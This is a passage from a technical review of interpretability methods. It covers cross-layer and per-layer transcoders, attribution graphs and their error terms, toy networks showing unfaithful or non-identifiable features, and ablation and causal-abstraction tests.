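where the second sum runs over all features in all layers, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of everything feature i writes, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A feature that is already strongly active therefore pays almost nothing extra for being stronger, which reduces shrinkage.

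Cross-layer transcoder features can write to several layers, which is useful because language models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but the original model may have used the longer chain.

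Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7%. So the larger model was harder to reconstruct, even with three times as many features. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights would take roughly 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

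### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

In the full replacement model, the cross-layer transcoder supplies the output of every MLP, while attention works as in the original model. The transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model. In the replacement model, its errors at earlier layers change the activations it receives at later ones, so these inputs are slightly wrong and of a kind absent from its training data.

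To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which stays closer to the original. They run the original on the prompt and record its activations. Then they fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their recorded values. At every layer and token position they also add an error term, the part of the recorded MLP output that the transcoder missed:

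e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s and w_s→t is a weight that stays constant for that prompt. Suppose feature B has a threshold of 1. Feature A is active at strength 2 and has a weight of 0.5 into B, so it contributes 1. Feature C is active at strength 1 with a weight of −0.3, so it contributes −0.3. The error terms contribute 0.4. The total is 1.1, and B is active.

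An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt gives the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. Those lead to features that promote "DAG", and other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

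That summary leaves out most of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the nodes and arrows that least influence the output. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

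### Why the local version always matches

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because the error term corrects the transcoder's output at each layer. Both models receive the same input at the first layer. The transcoder produces ŷ₁ and the error term adds y₁ − ŷ₁, so the sum is y₁ whatever ŷ₁ was. The second layer therefore also receives the same input in both models, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

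The final match would be perfect even if every transcoder feature had random weights, or if the transcoder always output zero, because larger error terms would make up the difference. An exact match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features mean anything or that anyone has understood the model.

It is more informative to measure how much the error terms contribute. In the example above, they add 0.4 to feature B's input. Without them, the input would be 0.7, which is below the threshold, and B would switch off. Ameisen and colleagues measure this over a whole graph with a replacement score. They start at the output and follow the arrows backwards, dividing the influence at each node among its inputs in proportion to the size of their contributions. Some of the influence reaches the words of the prompt, and the rest stops at error terms, which have no arrows leading into them.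 The replacement score is the share that reaches the prompt.

On a sentence from a patent document that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. Errors therefore account for 39% of the influence in the first graph and 63% in the second, even though both local models reproduce the output perfectly on this prompt. A second measure, completeness, covers only the direct inputs to each node and gives more weight to important nodes. The two designs scored almost the same on it, at 0.80 and 0.78. The two measures can differ this much because gaps compound along a path. As a rough guide, if 78% of the input to every node is accounted for, only 0.78⁴, or 37%, of a four-step path is accounted for.

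The exact match also holds only for the original prompt with its activations unchanged. The error terms are constants, so they don't adjust when someone changes an activation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

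### How often the next word agrees

Without error terms, a replacement model's output can differ from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the full replacement model and the original 18-layer model gave the highest probability to the same next token on short pieces of varied text. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the two models agreed 50% of the time.

This figure depends on the choice of test items. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy cases, such as the second half of a common phrase, on which almost any reasonable model would agree, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%. But the original model was right on every test item, so the replacement got half of them wrong.

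Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, their study of how language models manage a store of facts about a user between conversations. They used per-layer transcoders for four models from the Qwen-3 family. The replacements for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and the largest (14 billion) each agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts, and the replacements for the two models in between agreed on 97.3%. The KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats.

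These percentages come from 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% is 148 prompts out of 150 and 97.3% is 146, a difference of two prompts between the models. Each prompt tests only one token, at a position where the format leaves little choice. In one task, the prompt ends just where the model has to pick one of four commands (add, update, delete or none). Agreeing on that token is far easier than agreeing on an arbitrary word of running text. Mao and colleagues also include error terms when they trace circuits. If those terms were active in the agreement test too, near-perfect agreement would follow by construction, and rounding would explain the few exceptions. The result is therefore evidence that the transcoders match the models only if the test left the error terms out.

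### Replacing only the difference between two models

A replacement has less to get wrong if it covers only a small part of the computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a descendant that further training had turned into a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. They kept the base model's MLP in each layer and placed a small transcoder T, the adapter, beside it so that

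MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Attention and all other parts came from the reasoning model. Unlike the transcoders described so far, the adapters were trained partly on the final output. Their training objective combined the KL divergence from the reasoning model's predictions, the error in the internal states, a sparsity penalty and a "bridging" term. The bridging term penalised any change in the final prediction when one model's internal state at some layer was passed through the remaining layers of the other.

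Hu and colleagues measured top-1 error over 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's own text. Top-1 error is the share of tokens at which a model's most probable next token differs from the reasoning model's.

| Model compared with the reasoning model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with the sparsest adapters (0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
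| The same with the densest adapters (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| The same with ordinary retrained MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The second row is a control that shows how much the reasoning model's attention achieves without any adapter. The last row shows the result of the same kind of training without a sparsity requirement. The densest adapters come within a percentage point of that result, so requiring sparsity reduced performance very little. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences in training data, because they trained the adapters on text from another reasoning model.

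The adapters need far fewer active features than full transcoders, which typically use 20 to 200. But the adapters explain only what the additional training changed. Most of the computation still happens in the base model's MLPs, which are as hard to interpret as before.

### A test on image models

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Its image network is a 12-layer transformer that treats small patches of the image as tokens and adds one summary token for the whole image.

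The cross-layer transcoders typically explained between 89% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The fit was best in the first and last layers, and in one of the networks it dropped to about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced several consecutive MLPs, so each layer received the output of the replaced layers before it. Classification accuracy was best preserved when they replaced only later layers, or when they replaced all layers for the summary token alone and left the original MLPs to process all the image patches.

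In some cases the replacement classified images more accurately than the original did. This may be useful in practice, but it is still a mismatch, as when student models outperform their teachers. Classification is also a lenient test, because a moderately wrong internal state can still lead to the right class. Two of the three image collections have 100 classes, whereas a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

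### How errors add up over layers and words

Each layer of a replacement model adds its own error to those from earlier layers. Later layers could in principle correct these errors. Hu and colleagues tested for this by using adapters in only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one. In every case, the output was closer to the reasoning model's than when all the layers had adapters. Later adapters therefore do not seem to correct the errors of earlier ones.

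An adapter trained without the bridging term still had a low squared error in its internal states, but the KL divergence rose substantially when Hu and colleagues mixed its layers with the original model's. A change that produces only a small squared error can therefore still affect later layers.

Errors also add up over words. Suppose a replacement agrees with the original on 98.7% of tokens, both models always choose their most probable token, and disagreements are independent. The probability that they produce the same 100 tokens is

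0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

At 97.3% agreement, the result is about 6%. At 50% agreement, even ten identical tokens in a row would occur only about once in a thousand attempts.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because they are more common where two tokens are almost tied, and some kinds of text contain many more such places than others. Suppose that the replacement agrees on every token in half of all passages and on 97.4% of tokens in the other half. The average is still 98.7%, but now 54% of passages of 100 tokens match completely. With the same average, the share of matching passages could be anywhere from zero, if every passage contains at least one disagreement, to 98.7%, if a few passages disagree on every token and the others on none. The figure of 27% is therefore only a reference point, and finding the true figure requires letting both models write and comparing the texts.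 The rate for Mao and colleagues' replacements was measured at one carefully chosen position, so it may also not apply to the next hundred tokens.

A replacement can also be useful after its text has diverged from the original model's. If disagreements were independent, a top-1 error of 9.2% would mean that fewer than one in 10,000 passages of 100 tokens matched exactly. Yet the models with adapters wrote coherent solutions about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on one set of mathematics problems to 13,000 on a harder one. They typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. They reproduced the reasoning model's general behaviour well, but could not be used to predict its exact wording.

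### When pruned neurons match the output better

Transcoders are built on the assumption that individual neurons are the wrong units for interpreting a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this assumption in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by building a replacement model from the neurons themselves. For each token, they kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons in each MLP and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 10,240 neurons per layer, this alone left a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

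They then trained one linear correction for each layer. If y is the output of the pruned MLP, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

Training lasted 10,000 steps and minimised both the unexplained variance and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. After this light retraining, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still left substantially more variance unexplained. The same pattern appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, the unexplained variance fell below that of the transcoders, but the KL divergence did not improve.

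The two measures of fit therefore ranked the methods in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the variation transcoders capture has little to do with the model's behaviour. This is a realistic example of the problem with explained variance.

However, the comparison somewhat favours the neurons. The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better, while standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct activations. Transcoders trained on the output might close some of the gap. The pruned model also keeps the original weights for its remaining neurons, so it is partly a copy and should be expected to match well. Still, the correction is small, with about 6.6 million weights per layer for Gemma 3 4B, compared with more than a billion in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

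Pruned neurons are a useful alternative to transcoders only if people can interpret them. In automated tests, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse over the full range of activations. Transcoders also picked up fine distinctions that neurons missed. In a test with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Some other transcoders scored far lower. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as separate things.

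Many transcoder features nearly duplicate single neurons in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other. The layer has a similar number of neurons (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately), and about half of the matching features were near-copies of neurons. In one of the two training set-ups, many of the unmatched features had barely moved from their random starting values. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct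 activations well even when the data do not determine most of its entries, a problem of identifiability.

### What the replacements leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for the part of the computation that their transcoders miss. Some of it probably consists of features that the dictionary has no room for. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns.

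The size of the missing part also varies between prompts, so the average error can be a poor guide to a particular prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write password-stealing software even though the request used scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder's training data had contained little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because attempts to get around safeguards often use unusual text.

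Part of the remainder may have a simple structure. Pruned neurons reconstructed activations much better when they were given a direct linear path from the layer's input, so much of what they had missed was close to a linear function of that input. A few active features cannot easily express such a broad, smooth component, and in this case recovering it did not improve the output. But the scrambled request shows that other parts of the remainder can contain the information that determines the answer.

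A graph can also fail to explain a behaviour when its error terms are small. Replacement models of this type leave attention unchanged, and the local version fixes it at its recorded values, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

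Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about a well-known person requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them.

Finally, people have to interpret the features, and neither explained variance nor KL divergence measures the errors they make. Ameisen and colleagues often label a group of features by the word it promotes, for example "say 'during'". When they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them, and features covered fewer contexts as the dictionary grew. For addition, they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples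 of the text that activated them.

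## Tests on networks whose true mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so when two replacement models give different accounts of it, researchers cannot check which one is correct. For example, a good fit to the activations could not show whether the original model used the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features or the cross-layer transcoder's shorter version.

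Researchers can know the correct answer in advance by setting a small network's weights by hand, generating artificial activations from features they chose, or training a network under constraints that make its units readable. They then apply the usual method and compare its result with the known answer. One clear failure refutes the claim that a close match guarantees the right mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the method fails elsewhere.

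### A feature for something the network never memorised

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two units per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained a transcoder on this network with inputs in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the two-unit solution.

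Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. In one run it made up 5% of the data. The network still computed absolute values and had no special treatment for p, but the transcoder gained a new feature that contributed

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and λ and b are learned constants. Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. On p the sum is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and writes a 1 to each of the first three outputs, which is correct. On most other inputs the sum is below 2 and the feature stays off.

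Training favours this feature because of the sparsity penalty. The true solution needs three active features to handle p, one for each non-zero number, whereas the new feature handles p alone. Because p is frequent, using two fewer active features on it lowers the training loss. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

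Such a feature would correctly describe a network that had memorised p, as language models probably memorise some texts. This network hasn't memorised p, but anyone who read its mechanism off the transcoder would conclude that it had. They would also make wrong predictions near p. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the first output. The transcoder's memorising feature drops to strength 0.9 and, if it is the only active feature, lowers all three outputs.

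### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. At p, the network's slopes for the first three numbers are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. For the memorising feature with λ = 1, all nine slopes are 1. So the two mechanisms have different slopes at p, even though they give the same output there.

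Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing the full tables for a large layer would be far too expensive. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

which equals the full penalty on average, up to a constant factor, and is cheap to compute. With this term in the loss, the memorising feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three affected numbers remained slightly off.

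Olah gives two reasons for caution about the method. First, a transcoder might match the slopes artificially by learning barely active features with large weights, which can change the slopes with little loss of sparsity. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain many small slopes that are side effects of the sharing, and a good explanation should leave them out.

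Olah also asks readers to treat the note's results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all its claims. This warning matters more for the remedy, which Olah showed working only on toy problems, than for the memorising feature, which is easy to check by hand.

### Shortcuts across layers

Olah points out that a transcoder for a single layer can't depart far from the network's actual mechanism, because it has to reproduce the network's state after every step. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a first-layer feature can produce a later layer's result without the intermediate steps.

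*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

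If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four responded to the four inputs for which the answer is yes. The other four responded when one of the pairs matched, and they cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. The transcoder therefore represents the network as computing the answer in one step, but in the real network the second-layer unit needs the first layer's results, and removing that unit removes the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reproduced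 it perfectly, and they kept the second step.

The usual sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers therefore adds relatively little to the penalty, and adds nothing if the penalty only counts active features. The researchers suggest adding up each layer's length separately, which would remove this advantage, but they had not tested it. Another researcher who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how features were spread over the layers.

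In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for a test on inputs outside the training set. The transcoder was trained on every combination of 1 and −1, but the network also accepts other numbers, and a wrong mechanism should give wrong answers there. A hand-made shortcut illustrates the test. It adds up four features, each computing ReLU(s/2 − 1), where s is a different one of the four combinations ±(a − b) ± (c − d). The first feature uses s = a − b + c − d. This shortcut matches the network on all 16 training inputs. But for the input (0.75, −0.75, 0.75, −0.75), the network's first layer gives e = 0.5 and g = 0.5, and its final output is 0, while the shortcut's first feature has s = 3 and the shortcut outputs 0.5.

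Lange, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the test would be interesting but did not agree that passing it would establish faithfulness. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that they cared about unfaithful circuits only when they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. On that view, the two multipliers are equally good explanations of each other. But they may respond differently to damage, as the original and bypass adders do, so anyone who wants to predict the effects of interventions has a reason to agree with Lange.

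The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, an early open language model, a cross-layer transcoder often activated more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way used similar numbers in every layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let training divide 360 active features among the 36 layers of a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The third layer received 13.8 features, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. They consider the extra features in the early layers consistent with the argument that features can write to later layers with little penalty. But the middle layers also received many features, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, so the computation had not collapsed into the first layer.

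The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of how a model processes the same text. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In Gemma 2 2B, per-layer transcoders attributed "sell" partly to features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on unrelated texts. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the phrase. The intervention supports the per-layer explanation, since it changed the model in the predicted way, but doesn't prove it, because the per-layer transcoders may have missed a memorised route or added steps that the model doesn't use.

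### A correct dictionary that reconstructs worse

Sparse autoencoders can also fail on data whose true features are known. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 50 features, of which an average of 11 were active at a time. A sparse autoencoder that could use 11 features at a time recovered all 50 exactly, but one limited to five at a time instead learned directions mixing features that tend to occur together.

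The autoencoder learned the wrong features because they gave a lower error, not because training failed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to five active at once. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the one with the wrong features. When the limit is too low, a mixed direction can stand in for several features at once, which reduces the error. The researchers proved that the correct dictionary is then not a local optimum, so training that starts from it will move away. In a smaller model with two features active on average, they started from the correct features and lowered the limit to 1.8, and the features became mixed.

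Researchers often choose between methods by comparing reconstruction error at the same sparsity. On these data, that comparison would lead them to choose the wrong dictionary over the right one. In a real language model nobody knows how many features are active, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

### A language model with readable neurons

Artificial activations are much simpler than language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to get closer to real models in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token and sets the rest to zero. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

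Most of the neurons also seem to stand for something recognisable. One responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. When a second language model wrote a description of a neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active, it was right 86.6% of the time. It was right 60.5% of the time for neurons in a conventional model with about the same overall performance. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

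Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the third MLP, giving both the correct dictionary size and number of active features. For each true output vector, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The autoencoder scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. The closest of 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24. Across five variants of the sparsity rule, the autoencoder scored between 0.365 and 0.469 and the transcoder between 0.559 and 0.720.

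The autoencoder's low score is surprising, because it could have represented the true vectors and its limit of eight active features was correct. Too tight a limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, although tightening it to four reduced the score to 0.378. The autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error was only about 0.04, so it explained roughly 96% of the activations even though most of its directions were far from the true ones.

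Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its harder task. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the output an autoencoder is given, whereas a transcoder has to predict from the MLP's input which vectors the MLP will add. The transcoder might also have benefited from having almost the same design as the MLP, but it kept its advantage when the researchers changed its sparsity rule so that the designs no longer matched. Even so, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the reconstruction error was only 1%.

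### Perfect reconstruction with different features

More data or better training would not always solve the problem, because several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) study activations that all lie along a single direction v and differ only in size. They prove that infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly when the sparse autoencoder limits the number of active features but not their strengths.

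For example, let v be (1, 0, 0) and let the activation be (6, 0, 0). One dictionary contains v itself, and uses it at strength 6. Another contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), both used at strength 5:

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (6, 0, 0)

The second entries cancel and the reconstruction is exact. A third dictionary can use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) in the same way. In general, if u is any direction at right angles to v, the pair

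cos θ × v + sin θ × u and cos θ × v − sin θ × u

reconstructs an activation of size a when both features have strength a ÷ (2 cos θ). This works for every angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, which gives infinitely many solutions. A second, mirrored pair handles activations that point the opposite way. The features in one dictionary can also be almost at right angles to those in another, so two researchers with perfect reconstructions could report features that have practically nothing in common.

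A penalty on total strength breaks the tie in favour of the single aligned feature, which has a total strength of 6, compared with 10 for each pair. Delisle and Tan prove that features pointing exactly along the activation always have the lowest total.

Real language models come close to this simple case. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting values and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The example helps to explain why such features look important. Removing one of the cancelling pair leaves (3, 4, 0), which has lost half of the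 true signal and gained a false component of 4.

Adding a penalty on total strength raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. This solves the practical problem of unstable rankings. But the penalty makes the runs agree by favouring certain dictionaries, so their agreement doesn't prove that the model computes with those features. The problem of identifiability remains unless something other than reconstruction supports the choice of dictionary.

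### From small networks to large ones

Large models are more likely to share the causes of these failures than the failures themselves. Researchers train transcoders for commercial language models with the same kinds of sparsity penalty, on text that contains many repeated passages, so training also pushes these transcoders to memorise or skip steps. Whether they do so depends on how many features the shortcut would need. A lookup table for four two-valued inputs needs only eight features, but one that covered every combination of 40 such inputs would need about a trillion entries. Shortcuts are therefore most plausible for frequent phrases, such as the text of a licence, and less plausible for computations that must handle endlessly varied inputs.

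Success on a small case is weaker evidence than failure, because a small case is an easier test. Anyone who expects a method to work on a larger model after it fails on a small one needs a good reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their artificial activations from features at right angles to one another, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find, and real activations may not have it. Korznikov and colleagues' model uses real language, but they expect a network of its size to learn word patterns and simple story conventions, not abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

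### An explanation revised twice

All these tests assume that the account of the network's mechanism is correct. That assumption is safe when someone has set the weights by hand. It is less safe when researchers have tried to work out the complete mechanism of a small trained network, which is harder than it looks.

One well-studied task is combining two elements of a group, a set of operations that can be performed one after another and undone. The group S5, for example, is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as doing a and then b.

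*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The network then scores each candidate c by multiplying this product by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the diagonal. The paper supported this account with evidence from the networks' outputs and weights, and with experiments that removed parts of the networks.

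In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on S5 and on the rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks use a different mechanism, based on cosets, which are families of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. They described their account as a complete reverse engineering of the network.

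A simplified version of the two accounts shows why they are hard to tell apart. If each rearrangement is written as a five-by-five table of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes, the diagonal sum in the matrix account equals the number of objects that stay in place after doing a, doing b and undoing c. This sum is 5 when c is the right answer and at most 3 otherwise. A network that uses cosets could check, for each of the five objects, whether c puts it in the same place as a followed by b, and count the agreements. That count equals the diagonal sum for every a, b and c, so we can't tell from the scores alone which procedure produced them.

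Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure in the weights that neither account had described and used it to bring the two closer together. They also set a stricter test, that an explanation of how a network works should make it possible to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. For S5, their explanation gave such a proof about three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation did not give a guarantee that strong for the other 55% of the networks, although these networks have only one hidden layer and few enough possible inputs to check them all.

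## Intervention experiments and the many circuits that pass them

Researchers can rarely prove that an explanation of a language model is right, so they test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. If the circuit produces the behaviour, damaging it should disrupt the behaviour, and damaging other parts of the network should not. Interventions can rule out explanations that recordings cannot, as with the bypass adder. But a network often contains many circuits that pass the same test.

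### Removing part of a network

An ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. A common test case is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a language model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect-object identification. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual procedure as three runs of the model:

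1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a changed prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give one component the activation it had on the changed prompt.

If the model no longer gives "Mary" the higher probability, the component was necessary for the answer. Researchers can also run the changed prompt and restore one component's original activation. To test a whole circuit, they usually replace the activations outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

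The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Suppose a component's activation is 12 on the original prompt, 9 on one changed prompt, and 10 on average over many changed prompts. Zero ablation sets it to 0, resample ablation to 9, and mean ablation to 10. If the component supplies about 10 on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant, zero ablation will disrupt them even when the extra 2 on the original prompt doesn't affect the answer.

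The effects of ablations can also cancel out. If two components outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the score for "Mary", removing both leaves the score unchanged and the circuit passes the test, even though removing either one alone would change the score by 3.

### Causal abstraction

Ablation shows whether a component matters, but not what it represents. An interchange intervention tests what it represents more directly, by replacing the component's activation with the one it has on an input with a different correct answer. Researchers can then check whether the new output matches what their explanation of the network predicts.

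Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first adds the first two and then adds the third. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, s, the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher also proposes a mapping, which states that unit 7 of the network holds s. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, 1, 2 and 3. Both output 6.
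2. Run both on a donor input, 4, 5 and 7. In the algorithm, s is now 9.
3. Run both on the base input again, but set s to 9 in the algorithm and give unit 7 its donor activation in the network.
4. Compare the outputs. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the explanation passes for this pair of inputs. If unit 7 held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would output 1 + 12 = 13. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. A score of 1 for every variable and every possible swap means that the two respond the same way to all matched interventions. This relation between a simple algorithm and a network is called causal abstraction.

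### Thousands of explanations for one small network

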